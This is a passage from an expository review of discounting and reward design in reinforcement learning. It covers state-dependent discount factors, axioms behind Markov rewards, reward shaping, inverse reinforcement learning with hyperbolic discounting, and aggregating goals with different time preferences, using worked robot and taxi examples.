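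On the high path, plans worth 50 and 70 after a step are worth 50 and 60 before it. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, which is the discount factor in the table, and an intercept of 25, which is the reward.

We apply the proof to each state and action separately, so it doesn't relate one state's discount factor to another's. To get a constant γ, we need a further assumption, such as the temporal indifference axiom of Bowling and colleagues.

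Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, reach the same kind of formula with a single axiom beyond the usual four. They rank lotteries over finite histories instead of policies, and their axiom, memorylessness, requires that what has already happened never affects the ranking of what may happen next. They also identify the condition, additivity, that makes every factor 1, so that utility is a plain sum. Additivity implies that an agent can improve each part of a history separately.

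When the discount factor varies, choosing the better option for each half of a job separately can produce a worse combination. Suppose a robot can do the first half by method A, which earns 2 points and has a factor of 0.5, or by method B, which earns 1 point and has a factor of 1. It can do the second half well, for 4 points, or less well, for 3.5. Method A is better if the job stops halfway, and 4 is better than 3.5. But A followed by the better second half is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, while B followed by the poorer one is worth 1 + 1 × 3.5 = 4.5.

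*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops the continuity axiom. Continuity fails if, for example, an owner thinks no amount of dust could justify any extra risk of injuring a child. The reward then becomes a list of numbers, such as a safety score followed by points for dust, and the points matter only when the safety scores are tied. The discount factor becomes a matrix that multiplies the list. Future safety can affect today's value for points, but future points cannot affect today's value for safety. An event that ends the run has a factor of zero.

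### Factors above 1

Pitis's axioms require every discount factor to be positive, but they allow some factors to be 1 or more. A factor of 1.2 gives a reward 20% more weight when it is one step further away. Whether this makes the sum of rewards infinite depends on how long the agent can stay in states with such factors.

Suppose the high path is slippery. Whenever the agent tries to stay on it, there is a 50% chance that it slides down to the middle path, from where it jumps to the low one, which is worth 80. If staying high earns 25 with a factor of 1.2, its utility U satisfies

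$$U = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5\,U + 0.5 \times 80)$$

and so U = 182.5. An agent that never slipped would collect an infinite total, but the probability of never slipping is zero. The slips multiply the weight on the high path by 0.5 per step on average, which more than cancels the 1.2.

This makes the factor depend awkwardly on the environment. The utility is finite only if the chance of slipping is above 1/6. If an engineer improves the robot's grip so that it slips on one step in ten, its utility becomes infinite, even though the reward and the factor haven't changed.

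R. F. Meyer in 1976 and L. G. Epstein in 1983 derived the same formula but concluded that no factor can exceed 1. They assumed that every conceivable history has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If an action has a factor of 1.2, putting it in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by 1.2. Doing this 50 times multiplies the difference by about 9,100, and with enough repetitions the difference exceeds any bound.

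Pitis replies that many of these histories can't happen, so it makes no sense to ask an agent to rank them. A chess player doesn't need an opinion on a game in which White makes the same pawn move every turn. The reply is good for actions an agent can take only once, such as replacing its battery. It is weaker for the slippery cliff, where runs of any finite length on the high path are possible and their totals have no upper limit. A designer who insists on bounded utility should still reject that example.

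Economists also use discount factors above 1, to model periods when people want to save so much that interest rates hit zero. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, cite a study of government spending in which the factor temporarily rises to 1.02. They replace the usual requirement that the factor stay below 1 with *eventual discounting*: for some number of steps n, the expected product of the next n factors is below 1 from every starting condition. Under this and some technical conditions, an optimal policy exists and value iteration converges to its value.

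Whether this holds depends on how long the factor tends to stay high or low, as well as on its average. Suppose the factor is 1.1 in good times and 0.8 in bad times, and each occurs half the time. If every step is an independent coin flip, the expected weight on a reward shrinks by 5% per step. If good and bad times each have a 90% chance of lasting another step, the expected weight eventually grows by about 2% per step, because long good spells raise the average more than long bad spells lower it. If that chance is 80%, the expected weight eventually shrinks by about 2% per step.

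In Stachurski and Zhang's framework, the agent can't influence the discount factor. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) lets the factor depend on the agent's action and the next state, and proves optimality results without requiring every factor to stay below a fixed bound under 1. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) treats the factor as a state variable with its own equation for how it changes.

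### A reward with the same best policy

A defender of constant discounting can reply that the robot only needs to find the best policy, and a constant factor can always manage that. Pitis proves this himself. Let U*(s, a) be the true utility of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and U*(s′) the best utility available from the next state. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, we can set the reward to

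$$R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^*(s')\big]$$

Adding γ times the best value of the next state back to this reward gives U*(s, a), the true value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The best action in each state therefore stays the same. Pitis shows that for each γ, this is the only reward that preserves all the optimal values.

In the cliff example, this formula produces the same rewards we fitted at γ = 0.9. These rewards wrongly rank staying on the middle path above staying on the high path, but they correctly lead the agent to jump down to the low path as fast as it can. The mistake affects only policies that an optimal agent wouldn't choose.

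But this reply requires the designer to know the true optimal values before writing the reward. At γ = 0, the formula sets the reward for each action to U*(s, a), so the designer has already solved the whole problem.

The fitted rewards can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose someone fences off the low path. Under the true rewards and discount factors, an agent on the high path should stay there, since staying is worth 50 and jumping to the middle path and remaining there is worth −2. Under the fitted rewards with γ = 0.9, staying is worth −30 and jumping is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the agent jumps.

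Without the fence, the same thing can happen to an agent that hasn't yet discovered the low path. Pitis stresses that people, the only general-purpose agents he knows of, are rarely optimal, and that complex preferences may put the best policy out of reach of every agent. He gives a formula that relates a policy's shortfall under the fitted reward to its true shortfall. For an agent that stays in one state forever, it reduces to

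$$\text{true shortfall} = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\Gamma} \times \text{fitted shortfall}$$

Staying on either path falls 100 points short of the best fitted value. The true shortfall is 20 on the high path, where Γ is 0.5, and 80 on the middle path, where Γ is 0.875. Reducing the fitted shortfall tends to help, but the path with the smaller fitted shortfall doesn't always have the smaller true shortfall.

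So the choice of discount factor matters most when a designer wants to compare imperfect policies or reuse a reward in a new environment. Pitis suggests that programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour should infer both a discount factor and a reward. That seems sensible, but optimal behaviour alone wouldn't reveal the factor, because for every γ some reward explains that behaviour equally well.

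### Factors as chances of continuing

The most natural reason for a discount factor to vary is a varying hazard rate, which is the chance that the task ends at a given step. A 1% chance per step that a robot breaks down has the same effect as γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) describes how to turn a discounted task into an undiscounted one by adding a final state that the robot can enter at any step. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant factor may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action.

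Suppose a robot can reach a dusty room in 20 steps by the hall or in 5 steps by the stairs. It collects nothing on the way and 1 point per step once it arrives. An ordinary step has a 0.1% chance of breaking it, but one of the steps on the stairs has a 10% chance. If the discount factor for each step equals the chance of surviving it, the hall is worth about 980 points and the stairs about 896. If the designer instead leaves breakdowns out of the simulator and uses a constant γ, the robot takes the stairs at every γ between 0 and 1, because the stairs are quicker and neither the simulator nor γ reflects their extra risk.

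Long-lived machines need discount factors very close to 1. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process that acts once an hour and has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Its chance of continuing, used as the discount factor, is about 0.999998 per hour, which gives an effective horizon of 56 years. A factor of 1.2 can't be a chance of continuing, since no probability is above 1.

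*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to safety. A designer can require a high chance of survival at one random time instead of at every step. The chance that this time lies beyond a given step shrinks by a factor of γ with each step. This replaces infinitely many conditions with one, but the safety requirement then gives less weight to later failures. At γ = 0.99, a robot that is certain to survive for 300 steps and then certain to fail would pass a 95% requirement, because it has a 95% chance of surviving to the random time.

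### Attaching the factor to a transition

White uses a simulated taxi to show why her formula attaches discount factors to transitions. The taxi picks up a passenger on a grid and drives to a destination. It loses 1 point on every step except a successful pickup or drop-off. It loses a little more for turning, and this turning penalty doubles once the passenger is aboard. White treats the pickup as a subgoal and compares three ways of discounting what comes after it.

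With a factor of 0 on the pickup transition, the taxi reaches the passenger in the fewest turns, regardless of which way it will be facing afterwards. It then has to make more turns with the passenger aboard, and loses 8 points in all. With a factor of 0.1, the rest of the trip counts enough that the taxi arrives facing a better way, and it loses 7.7 points. White calls this use of a small nonzero factor *soft termination*.

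The third taxi has a discount factor of 0 whenever it is at the pickup point with a passenger aboard. It picks up the passenger, then drives one square away and back forever. Each return cuts off all later losses, and the taxi loses less by going back than by driving to the destination. The designer wanted to mark the pickup, but attached the factor to a state that the taxi can re-enter repeatedly.

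A constant factor close to 1 should in theory lead to the same route as soft termination, but White found that rounding errors often prevented this. She also proved that the usual calculations still converge when some factors are 1, provided the policy keeps returning to transitions with a factor below 1.

A designer can also use varying factors to remove impatience. *PlatoLTL* (2026), which trains agents to follow instructions written in a formal logic, mentions methods that discount only at steps where the agent makes a specified kind of progress. Suppose a robot has to keep visiting the kitchen, earns 1 point per visit, and applies a discount factor of 0.99 only when it visits. Endless visits are then worth 100 points in total, whether each trip takes 10 steps or 10,000. This keeps the robot from neglecting a distant kitchen but gives it no reason to hurry there.

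Other researchers let a program learn the factors. The obvious method is to adjust γ so that each state's value estimate agrees better with the next state's. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *AdaGamma* that this fails because the program can simply lower γ and so depend less on uncertain estimates. In one version of this method, the average factor fell to 0.9, the lowest value allowed, on all three test problems.

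AdaGamma instead chooses each state's discount factor so that a one-step prediction agrees with the total reward the agent collects over several steps. It uses a separate factor to add up those rewards. On a simulated walking task, this method raised a standard algorithm's score from 5,371 to 6,908. On a navigation task with hazards, the reward barely changed and the average safety cost fell from 53 to 29, though this cost varied widely between runs. Wang and colleagues also report significant gains in a four-week live test of a recommendation system at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company.

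These factors help estimate values from noisy data and don't express anyone's preferences. A state gets a low factor when the next state's value predicts later rewards poorly, even if the designer cares about those rewards as much as any others.

### Adding a constant to every reward

If γ is constant and the task never ends, adding c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every policy's value, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a proof. A designer can therefore score an ordinary step as 0 or as 10, as long as the differences between rewards stay the same.

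When a task can end, adding a constant to every reward can change which behavior is best. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes a job, and γ is 0.99. Finishing in 20 steps is worth −18.2 and never finishing is worth −100, so the robot finishes. If the designer adds 2 points to every reward, perhaps because an algorithm works better with positive numbers, finishing is worth 18.2 and never finishing is worth 100, so the robot avoids finishing. Knox and Stone's human trainers caused the same problem by giving more praise than criticism.

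Varying factors have this effect even if the task never ends. On the cliff, with the factors that match the designer's utilities, an agent on the high path prefers staying there, worth 50, to jumping to the middle path and staying there, worth −2. Adding 10 points to every reward raises the value of staying on the high path to 35/0.5 = 70. Staying on the middle path is then worth 10/0.125 = 80, so jumping down to it is worth 8 + 0.9 × 80 = 80. The agent now prefers to jump, because a constant bonus adds up to more where the factor is higher.

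To add k to every utility without changing any ranking, the designer has to add k(1 − Γ) to each reward. With k = 100, the designer adds 10 points for staying low, 12.5 for staying on the middle path and 50 for staying high. An action with a factor of 1.2 would need a deduction of 20. An ending has a factor of 0, so the full k is added to the last step's reward. In the job example, a bonus of 2 points per step doesn't change the ranking if the robot gets 200 points on the final step instead of 2. Finishing is then worth about 182 and never finishing 100, both 200 more than before.

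This is a special case of *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The designer gives each state a number, its potential, and adds γ times the next state's potential minus the current state's potential to each reward. Over a run, the potentials cancel except at the start and the end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in tasks that end, the final term must not depend on the agent's actions, which designers usually ensure by giving every final state a potential of zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that for a constant γ, ignoring changes to transitions that never occur, only a form of this shaping can shift the discounted sum of every possible run by the same constant.

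Designers can easily break this condition by accident. They often cut training into runs of fixed length to give the agent more varied experience, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that such runs can end in states with any potential, which can change the best policy. Naik's remedy for unstable learning, subtracting the average reward from every reward, is also a constant shift. It is safe for the endless tasks he considered, but in a task that ends, it can change whether finishing is the robot's best choice.

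## Which preferences over time can a Markov reward express?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number the agent receives at each step. If this is true, a designer who knows what they want can always find a reward that matches it. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences the hypothesis holds for.

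### Making the hypothesis precise

In their version, a goal is a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. The goal doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits which histories can happen.

One policy is at least as good as another if the histories it produces are at least as good as the other's at every length from some number of steps onward. The "sum" is White's formula, which assigns a discount factor from 0 to 1 to each *transition*. A transition here is one observation and the action that follows it. Under these definitions, the hypothesis is that for every goal, some reward and some discount factors rank all policies the same way the goal does.

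A reward that can depend on the whole history can express any preferences that satisfy the four expected-utility axioms. The axioms give every finite history h a utility u(h), and the designer can set the reward for each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, with no discounting. But the robot, or whoever rewards it, has to remember everything that has happened. For a Markov reward to express the preferences, they must also satisfy a fifth axiom.

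### Who has to wait?

The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot vacuum has a good day, h₁, or a bad day, h₂. One of the two days has to start with an extra step of waiting, t. The axiom requires the owner not to care which:

$$\tfrac12 (t\cdot h_1) + \tfrac12 h_2 \;\sim\; \tfrac12 (t\cdot h_2) + \tfrac12 h_1$$

Here t·h means transition t followed by history h, and ~ means "is exactly as good as". The chance of having to wait is one half either way.

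An impatient owner does care. If the good day is worth 10, the bad day is worth 2, and waiting multiplies the value of what follows by 0.9, then delaying the good day loses 1 point and delaying the bad day loses only 0.2. The owner would rather delay the bad day. A biased coin can restore the balance, and this gives the general axiom:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot h_1) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}h_2 \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot h_2) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}h_1$$

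At γ(t) = 0.9, the coin picks the delayed day about 52.6% of the time. Both gambles are then worth 10.8/1.9, or about 5.7.

The proof that this leads to a Markov reward takes a few lines. The four expected-utility axioms provide a utility u, and we can choose it so that the empty history has utility 0. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the transition by itself. Now apply the fifth axiom with h as the first history and the empty history as the second. Multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

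$$u(t\cdot h) + \gamma(t)\cdot 0 = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

and so

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Conversely, if this formula holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every h, so it is the same for h₁ and h₂. Rearranging gives the axiom.

The theorem fixes the rewards up to a positive scale factor. The designer can double every reward without changing the preferences they express, but can't add a constant to each, because the owner's preferences compare histories of different lengths.

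### The axiom chooses the aggregation rule

A designer who accepts the five axioms does not choose γ separately. If the owner's preferences satisfy the axiom with the same γ for every transition, the rule is geometric discounting when γ is below 1 and the plain running total when γ = 1. A transition with γ = 0 marks the end of an episode.

Bowling and colleagues count average reward as part of the γ = 1 case. They prove that a policy with a higher average eventually has a higher running total, and that if two averages are equal, the policy with the higher constant h from Blackwell's expansion eventually has the higher total. But ranking policies by their eventual running totals is an overtaking criterion. It differs from average reward because it counts a million points lost on the first step, which doesn't change the long-run average.

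Preferring a higher mean reward per step, across finite histories of any length, violates the fifth axiom, under which adding the same first step to two histories can never reverse their order. A single reward of 5 has a higher mean than two rewards of 4. With a 0 in front of both, the means become 2.5 and about 2.67, so the order reverses.

Bowling and colleagues show how their own axiom relates to the two from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh in the previous section, memorylessness and additivity, which is stronger.

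| Axiom added to the usual four | Factor on the future |
|---|---|
| Memorylessness | Any positive number, can vary |
| Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, can vary |
| Temporal γ-indifference with one γ | The same γ at every step |
| Additivity | 1 |
| Path-obliviousness | 1, and only the first and last states matter |

The fifth axiom caps the factor at 1, which memorylessness doesn't. It also allows a factor of 0, which represents an ending. The original form of memorylessness rules out endings because they make all continuations equally good, even if the owner ranked some above others before. Shakerinava and colleagues later restated memorylessness to allow endings.

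Additivity lets us replace the start of a history inside a lottery without changing any ranking. An even chance of h or nothing is as good as an even chance of nothing or h. If we put t in front of h in the first lottery and in front of "nothing" in the second, the two lotteries remain equally good by additivity. This gives r(t) + γ(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so γ(t) must be 1 whenever u(h) isn't 0.

If preferences are path-oblivious, the utility of a run is the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1 and no other reward. Path-obliviousness suits a goal like winning at chess, where only the result matters, but not gymnastics, where judges score the whole routine.

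### Complete preferences that leave policies unranked

The first of the five axioms, completeness, requires the owner to be able to rank any two lotteries over finite histories, but not necessarily any two policies, because policies can run forever. One policy is at least as good as another if it is at least as good at every length from some point onward, which is an overtaking rule. In Jonsson's alternating example, the owner can say which stream is ahead after any given number of steps, but the lead keeps switching, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. This is an inference from the definitions, and Bowling and colleagues don't state it.

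The same can happen with a constant discount factor. At γ = 0.5, compare earning nothing forever with earning 1, −3, 3, −3, 3, and so on. The discounted running total of the second stream is 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, and so on. This total approaches 0, so ordinary discounting ranks the two streams as equally good. But the total keeps changing sign, so the eventual rule leaves them unranked.

The theorem still holds, because the reward leaves exactly the same pairs of policies unranked as the preference does. But a designer who wants to compare every pair needs a further rule for endless runs. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is only one simple option, and Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call it "just one choice". Pitis uses his horizon continuity axiom for this purpose. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh take the limit of the utility as the run gets longer,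 and note that some policies may not be comparable if the limit doesn't exist.

### Goals that depend on earlier choices

A Markov reward can single out any stationary policy that assigns one action to each state. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, the designer can give the robot 1 point whenever it takes the policy's action and subtract 1 point whenever it doesn't. A Markov reward can't always express what the designer wants when the designer accepts several policies or wants to rank them.

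In 2021, David Abel and colleagues studied goals that divide a robot's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses such a goal if every acceptable policy has a higher discounted value from the starting state than every unacceptable one. The main result, as Abel and Ho restate it, is that every finite Markov environment has at least one such goal that no Markov reward can express.

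One kind of counterexample involves choices that depend on each other. Suppose the robot visits the kitchen and then the bedroom, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owner wants it to do one of each, in either order. If it has vacuumed the kitchen, mopping the bedroom must be better than vacuuming it:

$$r(\text{vacuum kitchen}) + \gamma\, r(\text{mop bedroom}) > r(\text{vacuum kitchen}) + \gamma\, r(\text{vacuum bedroom})$$

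So mopping the bedroom must have the higher reward. But if the robot has mopped the kitchen, then by the same reasoning vacuuming the bedroom must have the higher reward. No rewards satisfy both conditions. Letting γ depend on what the robot did in the kitchen doesn't help, because multiplying by a positive factor can't reverse the order of the two rewards. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom.

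Hicks's objection that discounted sums leave no room for variety has the same cause, and it applies equally to undiscounted sums.

The other kind of counterexample is less troubling. An owner might accept only policies that mop the bathroom, even though the robot never gets in there. Two policies that differ only in the bathroom produce the same histories, so no reward can distinguish them. Bowling and colleagues rule out such goals by assuming that the owner cares about what happens. It seems reasonable not to count this as a failing of the reward.

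### Risk, limits and incomparable aims

Other goals conflict with the four older axioms. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 point, with equal probability in this version, and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the owner subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean, the second plan is better, but the agent has to remember its first reward to carry it out.

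Recording that reward in the state fixes this choice but doesn't make the owner's preferences fit a reward in general. Suppose the owner scores each option by its mean total minus three times the variance. A certain total of 1 scores 1, and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75, so the owner prefers the first. If each option then has an even chance of being replaced by a total of 10, the first has a lower mean and a higher variance than the second. The owner now prefers the second, which violates independence.

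Limits on expected harm violate independence too. Suppose the owner wants as much dust collected as possible, but no more than half a broken vase per day on average. A careful robot collects 50 grams a day and breaks nothing, while a hasty one collects 100 grams and breaks one vase. The hasty robot exceeds the limit, so the owner prefers the careful one. Now suppose the robot works only if a coin lands heads that morning, and otherwise stays in its dock. The hasty robot then averages 50 grams and half a vase, which is within the limit, and the careful one averages 25 grams, so the owner prefers the hasty robot.

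An owner who puts safety strictly first, like the one in the previous section, violates only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that if there is a single kind of disaster, the utility of a run needs only two numbers. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second covers everything else. In the second, each step's reward is multiplied by the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so 10 grams of dust followed by a 10% chance of disaster count as 9 grams.

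These preferences are easier to act on than a limit on expected harm. Under such a limit, the best policy may have to randomise, and the best stationary policy may depend on where the robot starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that when safety comes strictly first, some stationary policy that never randomises is best from every state. But their proof requires every discount factor, including the one on safety, to be below 1, while their formula for the probability of disaster uses a factor of 1. To rely on the proof, a designer would have to discount later disasters, which gives up some of the intended protection.

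Some people may have no ranking to express. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the example of a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which may have no common scale of value. Completeness allows a person to call the two equally good, but then a breakfast with one extra strawberry must be better than the walk, and someone who finds them hard to compare may not agree. The paper recommends that researchers keep using rewards but stay open to other ways of describing goals.

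### Adding memory to the state

The usual reply to the kitchen and bedroom example is to record in the state whether the robot vacuumed or mopped the kitchen, which makes the reward Markov again. This works for any goal that satisfies the four expected-utility axioms, because in the worst case the state can record the entire history.

The more the robot has to remember, the more states it needs. The kitchen rule needs one bit of memory, which doubles the number of states. Recording which of ten rooms the robot has cleaned today multiplies the number by 1,024. Recording the order of its last ten visits to those rooms multiplies it by 10 billion. A robot that learns a separate value for each state would never see most of those states. The designer also has to know in advance which parts of the past matter.

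*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for someone whose attitudes to time and risk can depend on everything that has happened so far, and derives a step-by-step formula for their utility. The main requirement is that the person always agrees with their future self once the next state is known. The paper then looks for a smaller state to use in place of the full history.

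More memory also makes the discount factor less meaningful. If the state includes a clock, a designer can replace γ = 0.9 with a plain sum of rewards that shrink by 10% per step. This ranks histories the same way, but the discounting is now in the reward instead of the aggregation rule. Bowling and colleagues use this arrangement when the goal belongs to a designer instead of the agent, and the designer discounts the rewards before passing them to the agent. The five axioms therefore determine γ only after the state has been defined.

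### Asking the owner for the discount factor

If an owner's preferences satisfy the five axioms, a designer can work out the discount factor by asking questions. Setting h = t in the formula gives u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t), and so

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t\cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1$$

If one step of cleaning has a utility of 2 and two steps have a utility of 3.8, γ is (3.8 − 2)/2 = 0.9. This calculation divides by u(t), so it fails when u(t) is 0. The designer can then use any history h whose utility isn't 0, since γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t))/u(h).

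Bowling and colleagues include an algorithm for this. It sorts all the one-step histories and their two-step repetitions from worst to best, then finds, for each one, the gamble between the best and the worst that is exactly as good. The line that sets the discount factor appears to read γ(t) = u(t), with the same right-hand side as the line for the reward. This looks like a misprint, because the algorithm would then never use the two-step utilities it computes, and γ would depend on the arbitrary scale of the utility.

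This is too many questions for an owner to answer in practice. A robot with 100 possible observations and 5 actions has 500 transitions, so the owner has to judge about 1,000 histories. Sorting them takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, and finding each break-even gamble to within 1% takes seven more comparisons.

The answers must also be very accurate. In the example with γ = 0.9, 1% errors in the two utilities can produce any estimate of γ from about 0.86 to 0.94, or effective horizons from 7 to 16 steps. If the true γ is 0.99, the same errors can produce any estimate from 0.95 to 1.03, so the designer can't tell whether the owner is impatient. If γ is constant, asking about long delays works better. A delay of 100 steps at γ = 0.99 multiplies a reward's weight by 0.366, and a 1% error in that number changes the estimate of γ by only about 0.0001.

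### Inferring preferences from behaviour

A designer could instead use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward from people's behaviour. These methods usually assume that the person discounts geometrically. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what such methods can infer from the behaviour of someone who discounts in another way, such as hyperbolically.

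They first have to define what such a person would do. In their example, someone can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), exercise one step later (−16), and enjoy the benefits one step after that (30). A reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + t). At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home, worth 0. But once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

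| Type of agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Resolute: keeps to its first plan | Buys the membership and exercises |
| Naïve: makes a new plan at each step and expects to keep it | Buys the membership and goes home |
| Sophisticated: predicts its own change of mind | Goes home without buying |

All three types have the same reward and the same discounting, and with geometric discounting they would all behave identically.

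Skalse and Abate then assume that a person chooses better actions more often but not always, so the person's behaviour shows how much they prefer one action to another. Even an observer who knows exactly how the person discounts and has unlimited data can't determine the reward well enough to say what the person would do under a different discount function.

For example, suppose someone weights reward at the next step by 0.5 and slightly prefers 6 points now to an activity that lasts two steps. The activity might give nothing now and 10 points at the next step, or 5 points now and nothing later. It is worth 5 under either explanation, so both predict the same behaviour. But a robot that acts for this person with γ = 0.9 would choose the activity under the first explanation, where it is worth 9, and the 6 points under the second, where the activity is still worth 5.

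Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where runs always end, whatever the true reward, provided that the observed person and the robot give different weights to the next step. It arises even when both use constant discount factors, as long as those factors differ. Observing the person in other situations could help. In the example, the designer could offer the second step of the activity by itself and see whether the person wants it. Skalse and Abate mention earlier work that reduced the ambiguity by combining several environments, but only for geometric discounting.

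An accurate model of how people discount may not be the most useful one. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied a program that decides when to remind someone of a distant goal, such as recovering through physical therapy. The simulated people discounted hyperbolically, with weights of 1/(1 + kt). The program could model them as hyperbolic discounters or use a constant discount factor.

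A well-known approximation of hyperbolic discounting sets γ to e⁻ᵏ. At k = 0.2, γ is about 0.82, which gives a reward ten steps away a weight of 0.14, whereas the hyperbolic weight is 0.33. The approximation therefore overstates people's impatience. Under some simplifying assumptions, Moore and colleagues prove that a program using it sends every reminder that someone needs, but also some that nobody needs. They derived another constant discount factor that keeps this guarantee with fewer unnecessary reminders.

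When the program had to learn how its environment worked as it went along, the constant factor did better than the hyperbolic models, even when the program knew each person's true k. The hyperbolic models estimated people's values more accurately but missed more of the reminders those people needed. The experiments used small simulated tasks and no real people, but they give a designer reason to distinguish the discount factor that makes a program useful to someone from the one that describes what that person wants.

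## What happens when one agent serves goals with different time preferences?

An owner may be patient about some things and not about others, so they may not have a single discount factor to give the designer. A household robot may also have two owners, one more patient than the other. Even if a Markov reward and a constant discount factor express each goal perfectly, it may be impossible to express the combination with any Markov reward.

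### Playing today and working tomorrow

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that either works or plays at each step. Playing earns 0.5 points towards one goal, which has a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares about play mostly in the present. Working earns 0.3 points towards another goal, which has a discount factor of 0.9 because the benefits of work come later anyway. The agent scores each plan by adding the two discounted sums.

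| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. At the current step, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. One step ahead, discounting shrinks these to 0.25 and 0.27, so work is better then and at every later step.

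The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan in the table.

Neither goal causes this by itself. An agent with only the play goal would always play, and one with only the work goal would always work. Neither agent would ever change its plan.

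### Harsanyi's theorem

Adding the two sums may look like the mistake, but a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 leaves little alternative. It assumes that the preferences for each goal satisfy the expected-utility axioms, and that the combined preferences do too. It also assumes *Pareto indifference*: if two options are equally good for every goal, they are equally good overall. The combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant:

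$$V = c + w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$$

The weights are the same in every state and for every plan.

Pareto indifference requires two options with the same V₁ and the same V₂ to tie, so the combined utility can depend only on those two scores. For each goal, a lottery's score is the probability-weighted average of its options' scores, and the combined utility must average in the same way. Only a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂, plus a constant, has this property.

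Pitis deliberately allows negative weights so that, when everyone except a sociopath is indifferent, the combined preference can go against the sociopath's.

### Why no combined discount factor works

Pitis proves that when goals can have different discount factors, the combined preference can't satisfy the expected-utility axioms, dynamic consistency and Pareto indifference together. His proof also assumes that the method of combining goals works for any set of goals and gives each one some influence.

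The proof calculates the same quantity in two ways. Suppose the agent is about to take an action and is comparing two plans for what to do afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which one plan beats the other on goals 1 and 2, measured after the action. Measured before the action, these leads shrink to γ₁D₁ and γ₂D₂. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined lead before the action is

$$w_1\gamma_1D_1 + w_2\gamma_2D_2$$

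But if the combined preference is dynamically consistent, it has its own discount factor γ, as in the recursion for state-dependent discounting. The combined lead before the action is then γ times the combined lead after it:

$$\gamma\,(w_1D_1 + w_2D_2)$$

Because the method has to work for any goals, we can choose goals and plans for which D₁ is 0 and D₂ isn't. The two expressions are then equal only if γ = γ₂. We can also choose plans for which D₂ is 0 and D₁ isn't, and then the expressions are equal only if γ = γ₁. So the two goals must have the same discount factor.

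In the work-and-play example, suppose a plan for tomorrow gains 1 point of play and loses 0.8 points of work. Tomorrow, the agent will value the plan at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Today, it values the plan at 0.5 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.22. Multiplying the total gain of 0.2 by a single positive discount factor could not make it a loss.

Letting the discount factors vary with the state and action doesn't help, because the proof applies to each state and action separately. If the goals share a discount factor, the designer can add their rewards.

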